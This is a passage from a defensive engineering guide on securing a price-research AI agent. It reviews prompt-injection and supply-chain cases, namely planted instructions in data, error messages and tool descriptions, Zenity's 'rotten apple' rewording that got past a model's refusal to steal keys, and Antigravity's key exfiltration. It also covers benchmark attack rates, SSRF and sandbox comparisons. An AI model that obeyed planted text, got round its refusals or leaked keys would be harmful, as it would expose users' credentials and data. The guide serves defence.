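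Loading a pickle file can run code too, as the pdfminer.six flaws showed, and a script may load one on purpose because some datasets come in that format. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *litellm supply chain attack and securing python dependencies* recommends Ruff, which checks Python code without running it and has a rule for unsafe pickle loading. The electricity run can simply reject pickle files.

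Some cells become dangerous only when a person opens the finished table in a spreadsheet program. These programs treat text that begins with an equals sign as a formula, and in CSV files they often do the same with text that begins with a plus, a minus or an @. A formula can create a link whose web address contains the contents of neighbouring cells. If the company has added its own figures to the table, one click on the link can send them out from the user's computer, where the sandbox's rules don't apply.

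Unlike a CSV file, an XLSX file can mark a cell as text. But openpyxl and XlsxWriter, two common Python libraries for writing XLSX files, turn text that begins with an equals sign into a formula by default, so the export code has to override this. The text marking is also lost if the user saves the table as CSV and reopens it. Rejecting such text before the export is safer, since no real supplier's name begins with an equals sign.

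### Code that follows a planted instruction

A planted instruction can corrupt a script without containing any code. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Agents Under Attack*, give the example of an agent calculating total revenue. The database contains a comment to use the amounts as stored, but a planted file contains an instruction to multiply all revenue by 1.5. The agent has no rule about which source takes precedence, so it follows the planted file. In the electricity run, one supplier's spreadsheet could include a claim that its competitors' prices omit a network charge and need a 15% surcharge. The model would add one line of code to apply it, and a reviewer might take that line for a careful correction.

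The model also reads data while it works on the script. It usually prints a few rows to see what the columns contain, and if the script fails, it reads the error message and tries again. The rows and the error message can both contain text from the files, including planted instructions.

Error messages are a good place for an attack because the agent reads them while trying to fix the error. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* describes a demonstration by Mozilla's 0DIN team in June 2026. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, set up a normal-looking Python project, hit a routine error and ran the suggested fix. The fix fetched hostile code that gave the attacker remote control of the machine.

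A page can also offer a finished script. *AgentSpy* (2026), which presents a monitor for agents, uses 202 test cases in which a package of agent instructions contains a malicious one. It cites evidence that attacks through an accompanying script succeed more often than attacks written in the instructions, because agents usually trust executable code. A script can also do damage later. One changed the settings of Git, a program that manages versions of code, so that a later upload could go to the attacker. The monitor raised no alert because the agent never uploaded anything. The settings of a research agent's environment should therefore not carry over from one run to the next.

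### What the CIBER benchmark measured

*CIBER* (Ba, Li and Li, 2026) ran 57,000 attacks on agents that write and run code, and compared two designs. OpenInterpreter gives the model direct access to the command line, while OpenCodeInterpreter scans the code for forbidden syntax and runs it in a sandbox. The attacks covered 25 scenarios, such as reading sensitive files or getting an eval call to run hostile input. An agent can refuse in words and still run the code, so the researchers counted an attack as successful only if they found its effect in the test environment.

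OpenInterpreter ran with GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini, and OpenCodeInterpreter with three small specialised models. When the attacks came in ordinary language, 56.3% succeeded on average. GPT-5-mini had the lowest rate (48.0%) and GPT-4o the highest (69.3%), so the more capable model was not always the safer one. The researchers also ran GPT-3.5-Turbo in OpenCodeInterpreter, which allows a comparison of the designs with the same model:

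| Where the attack enters | OpenInterpreter | OpenCodeInterpreter |
|---|---|---|
| Faked conversation history | 87.1% | 66.9% |
| Generated code or its output | 69.6% | 72.4% |
| The user's message | 67.5% | 62.0% |
| A hidden trigger in the system prompt | 28.5% | 38.0% |
| Average | 63.2% | 60.0% |

The scanner and sandbox helped most against a faked history and did slightly worse when the attack entered through code or its output. Across all models, OpenCodeInterpreter averaged 53.3% and OpenInterpreter 60.2%, but this gap overstates the safer design's advantage. Its small models mostly could not follow the hidden trigger, so they looked immune to that attack. Without the trigger attack, the averages are almost the same, at 67.6% and 68.9%.

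The second row of the table is the most relevant to research agents but the hardest to interpret. In OpenCodeInterpreter, the researchers replaced the model's code with the malicious code, so the model had no chance to refuse. In OpenInterpreter, they put the malicious code into the output of an earlier step, and the model had to write it out again. The 72.4% therefore measures how much harmful code got past the scanner and sandbox, and gives little indication of how easily a planted sentence misleads the model.

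Attacks that described a harmful program step by step in words succeeded more often (62.5%) than attacks that supplied the code (48.4%). Ba and colleagues suggest that a model given a description writes its own code, which avoids the patterns the scanner detects. This is compatible with the finding *AgentSpy* cites, because the agent there ran a script file it often hadn't checked. Agents also blocked deletions more reliably than reads of sensitive files, which look like ordinary work.

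These percentages shouldn't be applied to current agents, because the models tested are old or small. Many of the successful attacks would also do little harm in a container with nothing worth stealing. CIBER is better evidence that a syntax scanner can't make generated code safe.

Ba and colleagues recommend marking all outside data as tainted and preventing the agent from turning it into code without a further check, such as human approval. A research agent has always read outside data before it writes a script, so nearly every script would need that check. The rule is much easier to follow if the script already exists and the outside data only supplies values.

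### Packages that the model invents or a page recommends

Python scripts usually get their packages from PyPI, a public index where anyone can publish. Installing a package can run its code before the script uses it.

Models sometimes name packages that don't exist. Normally the installation fails, but an attacker can register the invented name and wait for someone to install it, an attack called slopsquatting. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) tested five models on almost 40,000 programming questions each and checked the packages they named against the live indexes. Depending on the model, 3.6 to 5.0% of package mentions used invented names. (Earlier versions of the paper reported higher rates because they counted some correct names as inventions.) For Python, 3.9 to 5.9% of answers contained at least one invented name. All five models had 104 invented names in common,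 so one registration could reach users of several companies' models.

Someone registered 25 of the 2,282 invented package names (1.1%) within about six months, and at least one of these packages contained malware. If an agent writes 1,000 scripts and 5% of them contain one invented name, it will install a stranger's package about 0.55 times on average, assuming 1.1% of those names are registered. The real figure may be lower for scripts that process price tables, which need only a few well-known packages, or higher if attackers choose the names that models invent most often.

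Small models invent package names much more often. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model invented 35.6% of the Python packages it mentioned, and a 6.7-billion-parameter version invented 12.6%. Checking that a name exists also isn't enough. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the wrong names from small local models were already on PyPI as low-quality squats or lookalikes. Churilov found at least 23 suggested names that had once hosted malware.

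The bad package name can also come from a web page, as with the fake library that Zscaler documented. *"Stack Overflow for AI Agents" Sounds Great* reports a test in which a single poisoned document in a collection of API guides got Anthropic's Haiku model to add a nonexistent package in every run, without a warning.

*Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) tested nine combinations of model and harness on projects with manipulated setup instructions. The agents corrected obvious misspellings in essentially every run but nearly always accepted an untrusted source for a package. Changing the harness while keeping the same model reduced detection of one untrusted source from 10 of 10 runs to 9 of 30, but increased detection of another. One agent installed a lookalike package and, when the researchers asked afterwards, could list the checks it had skipped.

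Reminding the agent about security helped only with the type of problem the reminder mentioned. An ordinary program that checks each package's name, source and version before installation closed most of the gap.

### Genuine packages that turn malicious

A correct name doesn't help if an attacker has taken over the package. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how malware got into LiteLLM, a popular library for calling language models. The malicious versions were downloaded over 119,000 times in the 2 hours and 32 minutes they were online. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetched the latest version automatically. Reading the source code on GitHub would not have revealed the malware, which was only in the PyPI package, according to *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*.

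Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026) reports a similar attack on 17 November 2026. The malware in Microsoft's agent-framework package used a file that Python processes every time it starts, so it ran even if no script used the package. It collected keys from up to 300 other running programs and sent everything to an outside address in a single request. PyPI quarantined the first version after 31 minutes and removed the second after about eight minutes. TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* estimates about 150 downloads.

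Attackers also target data tools. According to Techzine's *Malicious Python package poses new supply chain threat*, attackers published a malicious version of elementary-data, a data-monitoring package, and it stayed online for about 12 hours. Another campaign infected bioinformatics packages and added lookalikes such as "rsquests". SC Media's *Mini Shai-Hulud ‘Hades’ variant affects 23 PyPI package versions* counts 473 package files involved in related attacks on PyPI and npm (the equivalent index for JavaScript) since June 2026.

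A lock file prevents unexpected updates by listing the exact version and hash of every package, including those that other packages need. The version number alone is weaker protection because one release can contain several files, and an attacker with a stolen account used to be able to add a new file to an old release. Willison (2026) quotes PyPI's July announcement that it now rejects new files for releases older than 14 days.

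PyPI also recommends waiting, for example three days, before installing a new release. None of the malicious versions of LiteLLM, elementary-data or agent-framework stayed online that long. But waiting also delays security fixes, such as those for the PDF flaws, so the builder needs a way to exempt them.

A private mirror, which is an internal copy of approved packages, must be the agent's only source. If the installer also searches the public index, an attacker can publish a package there with the same name as one of the company's own, and the installer may install the public one. For the electricity run, the builder can install a handful of packages from the mirror in advance and remove access to any index. An invented package name then produces an error, and the harness can respond with a list of the available packages.

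### A fixed script or a new one for each run

The builder can have a person write and review one script for all runs or let the model write a new one each time.

| | Fixed, reviewed script | New script for each run |
|---|---|---|
| What a planted note can change | The values in the table | The values and the code |
| Human review | Once per version | Every run, or never |
| A regulator changes its file layout | The script fails until someone updates it | The model usually adapts |
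| Same files, second run | Same table | Possibly a different table |

Regulators' files have many layouts, so a fixed script would probably fail often. A good compromise is a reviewed script with settings that the model fills in for each file. If the model chooses one of 40 columns, one of three units and one of six currencies, and states whether the price includes tax, there are 40 × 3 × 6 × 2 = 1,440 possible combinations of settings. A planted note can make the model choose the wrong settings, but it can't make the script open another file or start a program.

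If five of the 30 files don't fit this form, the model can write a script for them, but it should do so in a separate call that contains only the column names and a few rows, without the 120 web pages. An attacker can still put an instruction in a column name, but has much less room. Someone should read the script before adding it to the reviewed collection, because a planted line would then affect every later run. In the test with the poisoned API guide, the bad advice also got into a settings file that later sessions read.

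### Limits while the script runs

The script needs very little access. In the electricity run, it can read the 30 parsed files but not change them, so the originals remain available for checking. It can write to one empty output folder. It has no keys or network access, and the planning document is not on the machine because the conversion belongs to the public phase. Malware like that in agent-framework would find no keys and could not send anything, but it could still falsify the table.

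The network rule also has to cover domain name system (DNS) look-ups. In the 0DIN demonstration, the hostile code came through DNS, so blocking only web traffic would probably not have stopped it.

Limits of 60 seconds and 2 GB of memory protect against input that makes a simple operation use too much time or memory. Wang and colleagues warn that a few skewed values can increase the work of combining two tables by orders of magnitude. For example, if "PT" appears 2,000 times in a price list and 2,000 times in a list of tax rates, matching them by country produces 4 million rows. All of these limits depend on the sandbox to enforce them.

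### Checking the price table

A schema is a list of rules that a table must satisfy. The harness should apply it with fixed code outside the script's sandbox, since a compromised script could also report that its own output is correct. The electricity table could have this schema:

| Column | Type | Permitted values |
|---|---|---|
| Country | Text | One of the 12 country codes |
| Supplier | Text | Up to 60 letters, digits and spaces |
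| Price | Number | €0.05 to €0.60 per kWh |
| Tax included | Yes or no | Yes |
| Valid from | Date | Within the two years before the run |
| Source | Hash | The hash of one of the 30 files |

The table may have at most 50 rows per country, or 600 in total. These rules catch errors of format and scale, but a false value that looks normal gets through:

| Problem | Result |
|---|---|
| A price in cents, 24 instead of 0.24 | The price range stops it |
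| 4 million rows from a bad match | The row limit stops it, if the memory limit hasn't already |
| A formula in place of a supplier's name | The character rule stops it |
| "Recommended by all national regulators" as a supplier's name | Passes, with 38 permitted characters |
| A competitor's price multiplied by 1.5, from €0.24 to €0.36 | Passes |
| A competitor missing from the table | Passes |
| A false price of €0.17 instead of €0.21 | Passes |

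Some of these gaps are easy to close. The harness can accept only supplier names listed in the regulators' registers, which leaves no column with free text. It can also require at least one row from each file, or an explanation if there are none, and compare each country's row count with the previous run's.

The false price is harder to catch. If the same tariff cost €0.21 last year, a rule that allows changes of up to 25% accepts prices down to about €0.16, including the false €0.17. A 10% limit would reject anything below €0.189, but it would also flag a supplier that really had cut its price by 15%. The harness should treat a flag as a reason to check the price against the regulator's own table, not as proof of fraud.

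The harness can set bad rows aside, list them in the report, and stop the run only if more than 5% of rows fail. If one bad row caused it to reject the whole table, any supplier could block the comparison by submitting a single absurd price.

If the model is allowed to correct its settings or script, the harness should return only the row number and a fixed code such as PRICE_RANGE, as it does for parser errors. The model may also change the data just to pass the check. If 24 fails the check as too high, the model may divide it by 100, which is right for a price in cents but wrong for a monthly standing charge in euros. The reviewed script should convert a price only if the source file states its unit, and otherwise leave the price out.

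## Calling external data APIs without exposing keys or internal systems

The normalisation script can work without keys or network access, but a call to a data API needs both. Suppose the electricity agent uses a paid price database and an exchange-rate service. The table follows one call to the price database.

| Stage | What happens | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | The model requests the 2026 household tariffs for Portugal | A planted instruction makes it request something else, or repeat the request 500 times |
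| Key | A program adds the secret key | Other code in the run reads the key and uses it elsewhere |
| Destination | The program looks up the service's address and connects | The request goes to a stranger or to an internal system |
| Response | The service returns prices, notes or an error message | False prices or planted instructions reach the model |
| Storage | The harness saves the response with its time and parameters | The key ends up in a log, because some services expect it inside the web address |

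### Keys that any code in the run can read

Developers usually store an API key in a settings file, often called .env, or in an environment variable, a named value that a program passes on to every program it starts. This keeps the key out of the source code but doesn't hide it from other code in the same run. A model-written script or a malicious package inherits the environment variables and can open any file that its user account can open. *Faking the Pipeline* (Odson and Morris, 2026) describes a web page that got a coding agent to print all its environment variables, including an API key.

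The Antigravity demonstration described earlier shows how little the usual precautions help. According to PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*, the stolen cloud keys were in a .env file, which the user had listed in the project's .gitignore to keep it out of shared code. By default, Antigravity's file-reading tools refuse to open listed files, but the rule didn't cover the shell command that printed this one. A short Python script then encoded the keys so they could be included in the web address that the agent opened in its browser.

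The recommended settings let the model decide when a person should review its plans and commands, so a hijacked model also controls whether anyone checks its work. PromptArmor found three other ways to get data out without the browser. It gives no success rate, so the demonstration shows that the attack is possible but not how often it works. PromptArmor didn't report the attack to Google before publishing it because Google already warned new users about data exfiltration.

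Training a model to protect keys is not a reliable alternative to removing them. Willison describes an August 2025 attack by Zenity Labs on the coding tool Cursor. Because models often refuse to steal API keys, Zenity used planted text to ask for a "rotten apple" instead, and defined this as a long string with a particular beginning, one shared by a common type of access token.

### How a credential broker works

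A credential broker runs outside the sandbox and is the only program that holds the keys. In the electricity run, a call through the broker would work like this:

1. The agent asks for "household tariffs, Portugal, 2026". The request contains no key and no web address.
2. The broker identifies the run by its network connection, since each sandbox has its own, and looks up what this run may do.
3. It compares the operation and every parameter with that list, and checks that the run has calls left.
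4. It builds the web address from a template that a person wrote, adds the key and sends the request.
5. It removes the key from the response, in case the service has repeated the request in an error message, and passes the rest to the harness.

Malware in the sandbox can then search every file and variable without finding the key. A hijacked agent can still make any call on the list. It can request the wrong year, use up the budget, or put private text into a parameter. Country codes and years are easy to restrict to fixed values, but a free-text search field could carry a paragraph of the planning document to the provider. The broker should leave such fields out unless the task needs them.

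Whoever writes the list should consider what each call does at the service. The Google Forms case described earlier shows that a GET request, the type that normally fetches a page, can also store data, even though many programs treat it as read-only. A function that emails price alerts to any address would be an even easier way to send data out.

The broker should also discard any key the agent supplies. In the Claude Cowork attack described earlier, a broker that replaced the attacker's key with the user's would have sent the files to the user's own account. The electricity agent's broker doesn't need to offer uploads.

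### How a faulty domain check defeats the broker

Some brokers accept a complete web address from the agent and add the key only if the domain is correct. This saves writing a template for every call, but an error in the domain check can expose the key. *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik, 2025) reports such an error in Browser Use, a popular open-source browser agent.

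Browser Use has a simple feature similar to a credential broker. The developer gives each secret a name, such as "x_password", and the model receives only the names. When the model outputs a command to type "x_password" into a form, the program substitutes the real password. Developers can also set a list of permitted domains.

The faulty check treated everything before the first colon as the domain, because a colon often separates the domain from a port number. But a web address can also include a username and password before the domain, in the form `username:password@domain`. An attacker could use a permitted domain as the username and put their own domain after the @ sign. The check would approve the address, and the browser would connect to the attacker's domain.

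A broker with the same error would expose its key in a single request, because it would treat the attacker's address as the price database's and send the key to the attacker's server.

Browser Use's secrets were at risk even without this error. Mudryi and colleagues believe that the developers meant the domain list to protect the secrets, but found no code that connected the two. The agent could therefore type one permitted site's password into a form on another permitted site. Without a list, the check approved every address. In their demonstration, the researchers set no list and planted instructions in a public GitHub issue telling the agent to submit all its secrets to their server.

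Version 0.1.45 fixed the domain check. Mudryi and colleagues rate the flaw critical (9.3 out of 10), while Tenable's *CVE-2025-47241* rates it medium. Its severity depends on what the agent can reach. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-300* (2026) warns that an attacker could also use the flaw to explore services on the same machine and the internal network, which would matter much more on a company server than in an empty sandbox.

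A broker that builds its own addresses avoids the problem because it never has to parse an untrusted address. If the agent has to supply the address, the broker should reject any that contains a username, and use the same parser for the check and the connection.

### Requests that reach internal systems

In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker gets someone else's server to send a request that the attacker could not send directly, usually to an internal system that trusts requests from inside the network. A common target is a cloud provider's metadata service, an internal address where a virtual machine can fetch its settings and temporary access tokens.

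ChatGPT had such a flaw in 2025 in "Actions", the calls to outside APIs that users can define when they build a custom version of ChatGPT. OpenAI's servers send these requests. SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Vulnerability Exposed Underlying Cloud Infrastructure* reports that the security engineer Jacob Krut used Actions to reach the metadata service of Microsoft's Azure cloud.

Actions accepted only encrypted HTTPS addresses, and the metadata service uses plain HTTP, so Krut could not call it directly. *ChatGPT Exploited Through SSRF Flaw in Custom GPT Actions* (Underhill, 2025) reports that he instead entered a permitted HTTPS address that redirected to the metadata service, and OpenAI's server followed the redirect. Azure still refused the request because it lacked a required header, a line of information sent along with a request. But Actions let users choose the name of the header that carries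 their API key, so Krut used that setting to supply the missing one. He received a token for Azure's management interface. OpenAI rated the flaw as high severity and fixed it quickly.

Krut entered the address as a user. A research agent could also get the address from a web page or an API response.

An address check must examine the IP address the program will connect to. The owner of a domain chooses which IP address the domain name system (DNS) returns for it, so an attacker can register a harmless-looking domain and point it at an internal address. The attacker can also change the DNS answer between the check and the connection, which is called DNS rebinding. To prevent this, the program should look up the name once, check the IP address and connect to exactly that address. It must repeat these steps for every redirect.

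| What the program checks | What can still get through |
|---|---|
| The name in the original address | A name that points to an internal address; a redirect |
| The numerical address, with a second look-up for the connection | A different answer to the second look-up; a redirect |
| The numerical address it connects to, for the original request only | A redirect to an internal address |
| The numerical address it connects to, for every redirect too | A permitted outside service that forwards requests or stores data for an attacker |

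Redirects can also expose keys. Many HTTP libraries remove the standard authorisation header when a redirect leads to another domain, but they may still forward custom headers, which many data services use for keys. Data APIs rarely need redirects, so the broker can reject them.

The electricity agent's broker needs to reach only two services, so an allowlist is practical. The fetch tool has to reach much of the web, so it needs a rule that blocks all internal addresses, including the metadata service. Underhill recommends switching the metadata service off where possible, or requiring its newer version, which answers only authorised requests.

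Default settings may not include any of these rules. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-69222* describes a flaw in LibreChat, an open-source chat program that lets users connect agents to outside services. By default, the program didn't restrict which services the agents could call, so they could reach internal components such as the one that retrieves stored documents. The flaw is rated 9.1 out of 10 for severity. The entry lists version 0.8.1-rc2 as both vulnerable and the fix, so installing a later version is safer.

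Attackers look for server-side request forgery (SSRF) flaws. ThaiCERT's *SSRF Vulnerability in Open-Source ChatGPT Developed by Chinese Developer Exploited in Attacks* (2025) describes attacks on a chat tool that has no connection to OpenAI. The security firm Veriti counted 10,479 attempts to exploit the flaw in one week, all from a single IP address. This count doesn't measure how many attempts succeeded. The flaw was rated only medium severity, so builders shouldn't use severity alone to decide what to fix first.

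### Hostile responses from data services and tool servers

An API response may be untrustworthy even when the agent uses the correct key and destination. The provider may be dishonest, an intruder may control its server, or the provider may pass on text that strangers have submitted. None of the 34 studies that Luo and colleagues collected up to September 2026 covers an attacker who controls such a service. There is therefore little evidence on how often these attacks would succeed, but the way APIs work makes them possible.

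An attacker can plant instructions in an error message or in any text field, such as a supplier's name or a note about a tariff. For example, the attacker could use a false error message to tell the agent that the service now requires a "project description" with every request, so that the agent sends details of the planning document. The harness should keep only the fields the task needs, apply the same kind of schema as for the price table, and replace error messages with fixed codes such as KEY_REJECTED or RATE_LIMIT.

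An API's response can also influence where the next request goes. Many APIs split long lists into pages and include the web address of the next page in each response. If the API client opens that address automatically and attaches the key, a malicious response can send the key to an outside server or direct the request to an internal system. The broker should accept only a page number or a short marker from the response and insert it into its own URL template.

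The API key identifies the customer, so a dishonest provider can also return false prices to one customer and correct prices to everyone else. Luo and colleagues recommend research into fetching the same data by several routes and comparing the responses. A second account under another name would be one such route. An easier check is to compare the prices that decide the result with the regulators' own tables.

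By checking the cheapest offer in each of the 12 countries, the harness can catch a winning price that the provider has falsely lowered. But if the provider instead raises the price of the supplier that is really the cheapest, the new winner's price will be correct and the check will find nothing. The harness should therefore also check any supplier that has lost first place since the previous run, which adds at most 12 comparisons if each country had a single winner.

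A tool server offers an agent a set of tools through a common protocol, usually the Model Context Protocol (MCP). It also supplies the tools' descriptions, which the harness puts in the model's context before the agent makes any call. A malicious server can supply a description that makes the model prefer its tool to a legitimate one, or that requests information the tool doesn't need. Luo and colleagues cite a study of attacks on tool selection and conclude that the choice among several search tools is open to attack.

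A builder can review the tool descriptions once, store a hash of each and refuse to load any that have changed. The server can still change what a tool does without changing its description, so the server should receive only the parameters and the key for its own service.

A trustworthy tool server can also deliver hostile text. In the attack on Cursor, an outsider emailed a company's support system, which turned the email into a ticket in the project tool Jira. Cursor then read the ticket through an MCP server. In a reply that Willison quotes, Cursor recommended reviewing each server and using only those that access trusted content. A research agent can rarely limit itself to such servers, since even a reputable database may contain text submitted by suppliers.

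### Attacks that run up costs

A denial-of-wallet attack makes the agent spend money, for example by getting it to repeat paid calls. *Agent-Fence* (Puppala, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 classes of attack on eight agent designs, all with the same model (Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct) and the same 91 research questions. Denial of wallet succeeded most often, at 62%, followed by attacks that confuse the agent about who has authorised an action, at 54%. When the researchers switched off retries in two of the designs, exposure to cost attacks fell significantly.

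The 62% figure is hard to reconcile with another result in the paper. Puppala and colleagues mark a design as exposed if an attack succeeds in at least 30% of runs under standard settings. They mark only three of the eight designs as exposed to denial of wallet. Even if the attack succeeded in every run against those three and almost 30% of runs against the other five, the average would be about 56%. So 62% can't be a simple average over all eight designs under those settings. The result for retries is more useful to a builder because it points to a specific cause.

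Retries multiply when several parts of the system make them independently. If the model, the harness and the API client each try a failing call three times, one request can become 27 calls. A hostile service can trigger this by returning false errors. The broker should therefore count every attempt, including failed ones.

A provider that charges per call may profit from extra calls without planting instructions for the agent. If it delivers 600 price rows in pages of 10 instead of 100, the agent needs 60 calls instead of 6.

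Model costs can grow faster than API charges. Suppose each API response adds 2,000 tokens to the context, and the model rereads all the earlier responses at each step. After *n* calls, it has read 2,000 × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens of API responses. That is 420,000 tokens for 20 calls and 40.2 million for 200, so ten times as many calls cost almost 100 times as much. At a hypothetical price of €1 per million tokens, the 200 calls would add €40.20 to the model bill. Many model providers charge less for text the model has already read, which would reduce this amount.

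The harness can avoid most of this token use by saving each response to a file and giving the model only a short status line. If each status line is 50 tokens and the model rereads the earlier ones at every call, 200 calls use about 1 million tokens in total. The status line also leaves no room for instructions planted in the API response.

Limiting the number of calls doesn't stop every cost attack. Luo and colleagues cite OverThink, which puts decoy problems into retrieved text so that a reasoning model uses more tokens on thinking. A run therefore needs separate limits on API spending and tokens. The broker should deduct a call's highest possible price from the budget before sending the call and refund any difference later. If it deducted the price afterwards, 50 simultaneous calls could all pass the budget check when the budget covered only one.

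The company also needs a spending limit across all runs. If a hostile page appears in 1,000 runs and each costs just under the €10 limit per run, the total is nearly €10,000. A combined limit of €100 per day would stop the calls after about ten such runs.

### How much a stolen key can cost

The possible loss depends on what the key permits and how long it works. Suppose a key allows at most *N* calls and works for *t* seconds, the service accepts up to *r* calls per second, and the most expensive permitted call costs *p*. The largest possible charge is *p* × min(*N*, *r* × *t*).

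The electricity run might need about 65 calls, so a limit of 200 leaves room for retries. The table assumes that the service accepts one call per second and charges at most €0.05 per call. All these prices and rates are invented.

| Key | Most calls | Largest charge |
|---|---|---|
| Read access, 200 calls, one hour | 200 | €10 |
| Read access, no call limit, one hour | 3,600 | €180 |
| Read access, 200 calls, 90 days | 200 | €10 |
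| No restrictions, 90 days | 7,776,000 | €388,800, plus any damage from changed or deleted data |

The call limit keeps the charge at €10 whether the key lasts an hour or 90 days. The short lifetime helps protect the account's past queries, which could reveal the company's plans. If a thief finds the key in a log the next morning, a one-hour key will have expired, but a 90-day key may still give access to those queries.

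Limiting the types of call matters too. If the key also allows bulk reports at €20 each, 200 calls can cost €4,000. Permission to create new keys is the most dangerous, because a thief can use a one-hour key to make another that lasts for months. Revoking the original key after the run may not disable the new one.

These limits protect against theft only if the provider enforces them, because a thief can use the key from another computer and bypass the broker. If a provider offers only unrestricted keys, the company can open a separate prepaid account for the agent. If the account holds €50 and has no automatic top-up, a thief can spend at most €50. Willison similarly advises tying coding agents' keys to non-production accounts (accounts that don't run live services) with strict spending limits.

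## Isolating the browser, the parsers and the scripts

Isolating a component, such as the PDF parser, means assuming that an attacker has already taken it over and limiting what it can reach. Rules such as "no keys" and "no network access" help only if the sandbox enforces them against hostile code, and sandboxes differ a lot in how well they do this.

### What a hijacked parser can reach

If a malicious file takes over the parser in the electricity run, the damage depends on five kinds of access. The builder has to limit each one separately.

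| Access to | What the attacker gains | Limit in the electricity run |
|---|---|---|
| Files | The planning document, or a chance to change other prices | One downloaded file, read-only, and one empty output folder |
| Network | A way to send data out or fetch more hostile code | No connections, including name look-ups |
| Credentials | Keys that may still work after the run | No keys in files, variables or memory |
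| Other runs | Another team's research, or influence on the next report | A new environment for each file, with nothing shared |
| Host system | Control of the machine and every sandbox on it | A separate kernel, or a strict filter in front of the host's kernel |

A virtual machine mainly helps with the last row. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) describes a sandbox that runs coding agents on Macs in a small virtual machine. For convenience, it gives the agent full access to the folder in which the user started it. The agent can't touch the rest of the Mac, but it can read, change or delete anything in that folder, so the virtual machine doesn't protect the planning document if it is stored there.

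Prasakis treats the sandbox's boundary with its host separately from its boundary with other machines. Network limits protect the data in the sandbox and also protect other people's systems from a hijacked agent. A company that tests only whether code can break out to the host will miss the risks to both.

### Four types of sandbox

The kernel is the central part of an operating system and controls files, memory and devices. Programs use system calls to request actions from it, such as opening a file or starting another program. A flaw in how the kernel handles one of these calls can give a program control of the whole machine. The common types of sandbox differ mainly in how much of the host's kernel they expose to hostile code.

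Process restrictions limit what a program can do while it runs on the host's kernel. On Linux, for example, a filter called seccomp can block chosen system calls, and Landlock can limit which folders a program may open. These restrictions add almost no overhead, but a flaw in any call the filter permits exposes the host. According to Prasakis, the sandboxes built into Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini tool don't give the agent a separate kernel.

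A container gives a program its own view of files, processes and network connections, but the program still runs on the host's kernel. The software that sets up the container can also have flaws. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, gives the example of a 2024 flaw in runc, a program that starts containers. The flaw left open a reference to a host folder, which a crafted container could use to reach the host's files.

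gVisor puts a second kernel between the program and the host. This kernel, the Sentry, is itself an ordinary program that intercepts system calls and handles most of them without the host's kernel. According to Agent Sandbox's *gVisor Isolation*, an attacker who breaks out of the container reaches only gVisor's kernel. gVisor doesn't need hardware support for virtual machines, which helps on rented servers that lack it. It supports most Linux system calls but not all, so a builder should test the parser and the data libraries in it first.

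A microVM runs its own Linux kernel on simulated hardware. Firecracker, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) developed, simulates very little hardware. AWS lists a network card, a disk and a one-button keyboard for resetting the machine. An attacker who controls everything inside the microVM still needs a flaw in Firecracker or in KVM, the part of the host's kernel that runs virtual machines, to reach the host.

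Kata Containers puts each container in a virtual machine, so a company can keep its existing container tools. The paper *Firecracker* names Kata among the projects built on QEMU, a general-purpose computer emulator with over 1.4 million lines of code. LWN puts Firecracker itself at around 50,000 lines. A smaller program has fewer places for flaws, although line counts are only a rough guide.

| Type | What stands between hostile code and the host | Start-up | Extra memory |
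|---|---|---|---|
| Process restrictions | A filter in the host's own kernel | No second kernel to start | Almost none |
| Container | Separate views of files, processes and network on the host's kernel | No second kernel to start | Little |
| gVisor | A second kernel that runs as an ordinary program, and a filter around it | Varies; measure with the real scripts | Varies; measure with the real scripts |
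| Firecracker | A guest kernel, a small virtual machine program and KVM | About 125 to 140 milliseconds | Under 5 MB, plus the guest's own memory |
| Kata | A guest kernel and a virtual machine program such as QEMU | Depends on the virtual machine program | Depends on the virtual machine program |

Firecracker's start-up times date from its early years and apply to one type of Amazon server. AWS gives a time of under 125 milliseconds. LWN gives about 12 milliseconds for the Firecracker process and another 125 milliseconds until the first program inside the virtual machine starts. Loading Python and a parser takes additional time in any sandbox.

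Firecracker's overhead of at most 5 MB per virtual machine hardly matters in practice, because the guest itself needs far more memory. If four parsers run at once with 1 GB each, they need 4 GB, and Firecracker adds at most 20 MB.

### A comparison of five products

*AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) tested five products at their default settings on one Linux server. E2B, Arrakis and microsandbox use microVMs, each with a different engine (the program that does the isolating). Daytona uses ordinary containers, and the fifth is gVisor itself. The study assumes a company runs untrusted code on its own machines, as in the electricity example. It doesn't cover attacks between customers who share a machine.

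The researchers ran harmless probes inside each sandbox and collected public records of flaws and updates. They didn't try to break out, so the results show what opportunities an attacker would have, not how often an attack would succeed. The table is current as of May 2026.

| Product and engine | Types of host system call in use | Risky kernel features within reach (of 14) | Host details leaked (of 28) | Published flaws in 24 months (escapes) | Engine version in the product |
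|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gVisor | 41 | 5 | 2 | 3 (0) | Current |
| E2B, self-hosted (Firecracker) | 13 | 7 | 0 | 2 (2) | Unchanged for 399 days |
| microsandbox (libkrun) | 25 | 11 | 0 | 0 (0) | New version every 1 to 3 months |
| Daytona (runc) | 62 | 11 | 10 | 4 (4) | Current |
| Arrakis (Cloud Hypervisor) | 8 | 12 | 1 | 2 (1) | Unchanged for 471 days |

The two measures of attack surface rank the products differently. To measure system calls, the researchers loaded two common data libraries in each sandbox and recorded which types of call reached the host's kernel. The microVMs needed the fewest. Hostile code may be able to trigger other types if the sandbox's filter permits them. Firecracker's filter permits 55 types and gVisor's permits 84. Neither microsandbox nor Daytona had such a filter.

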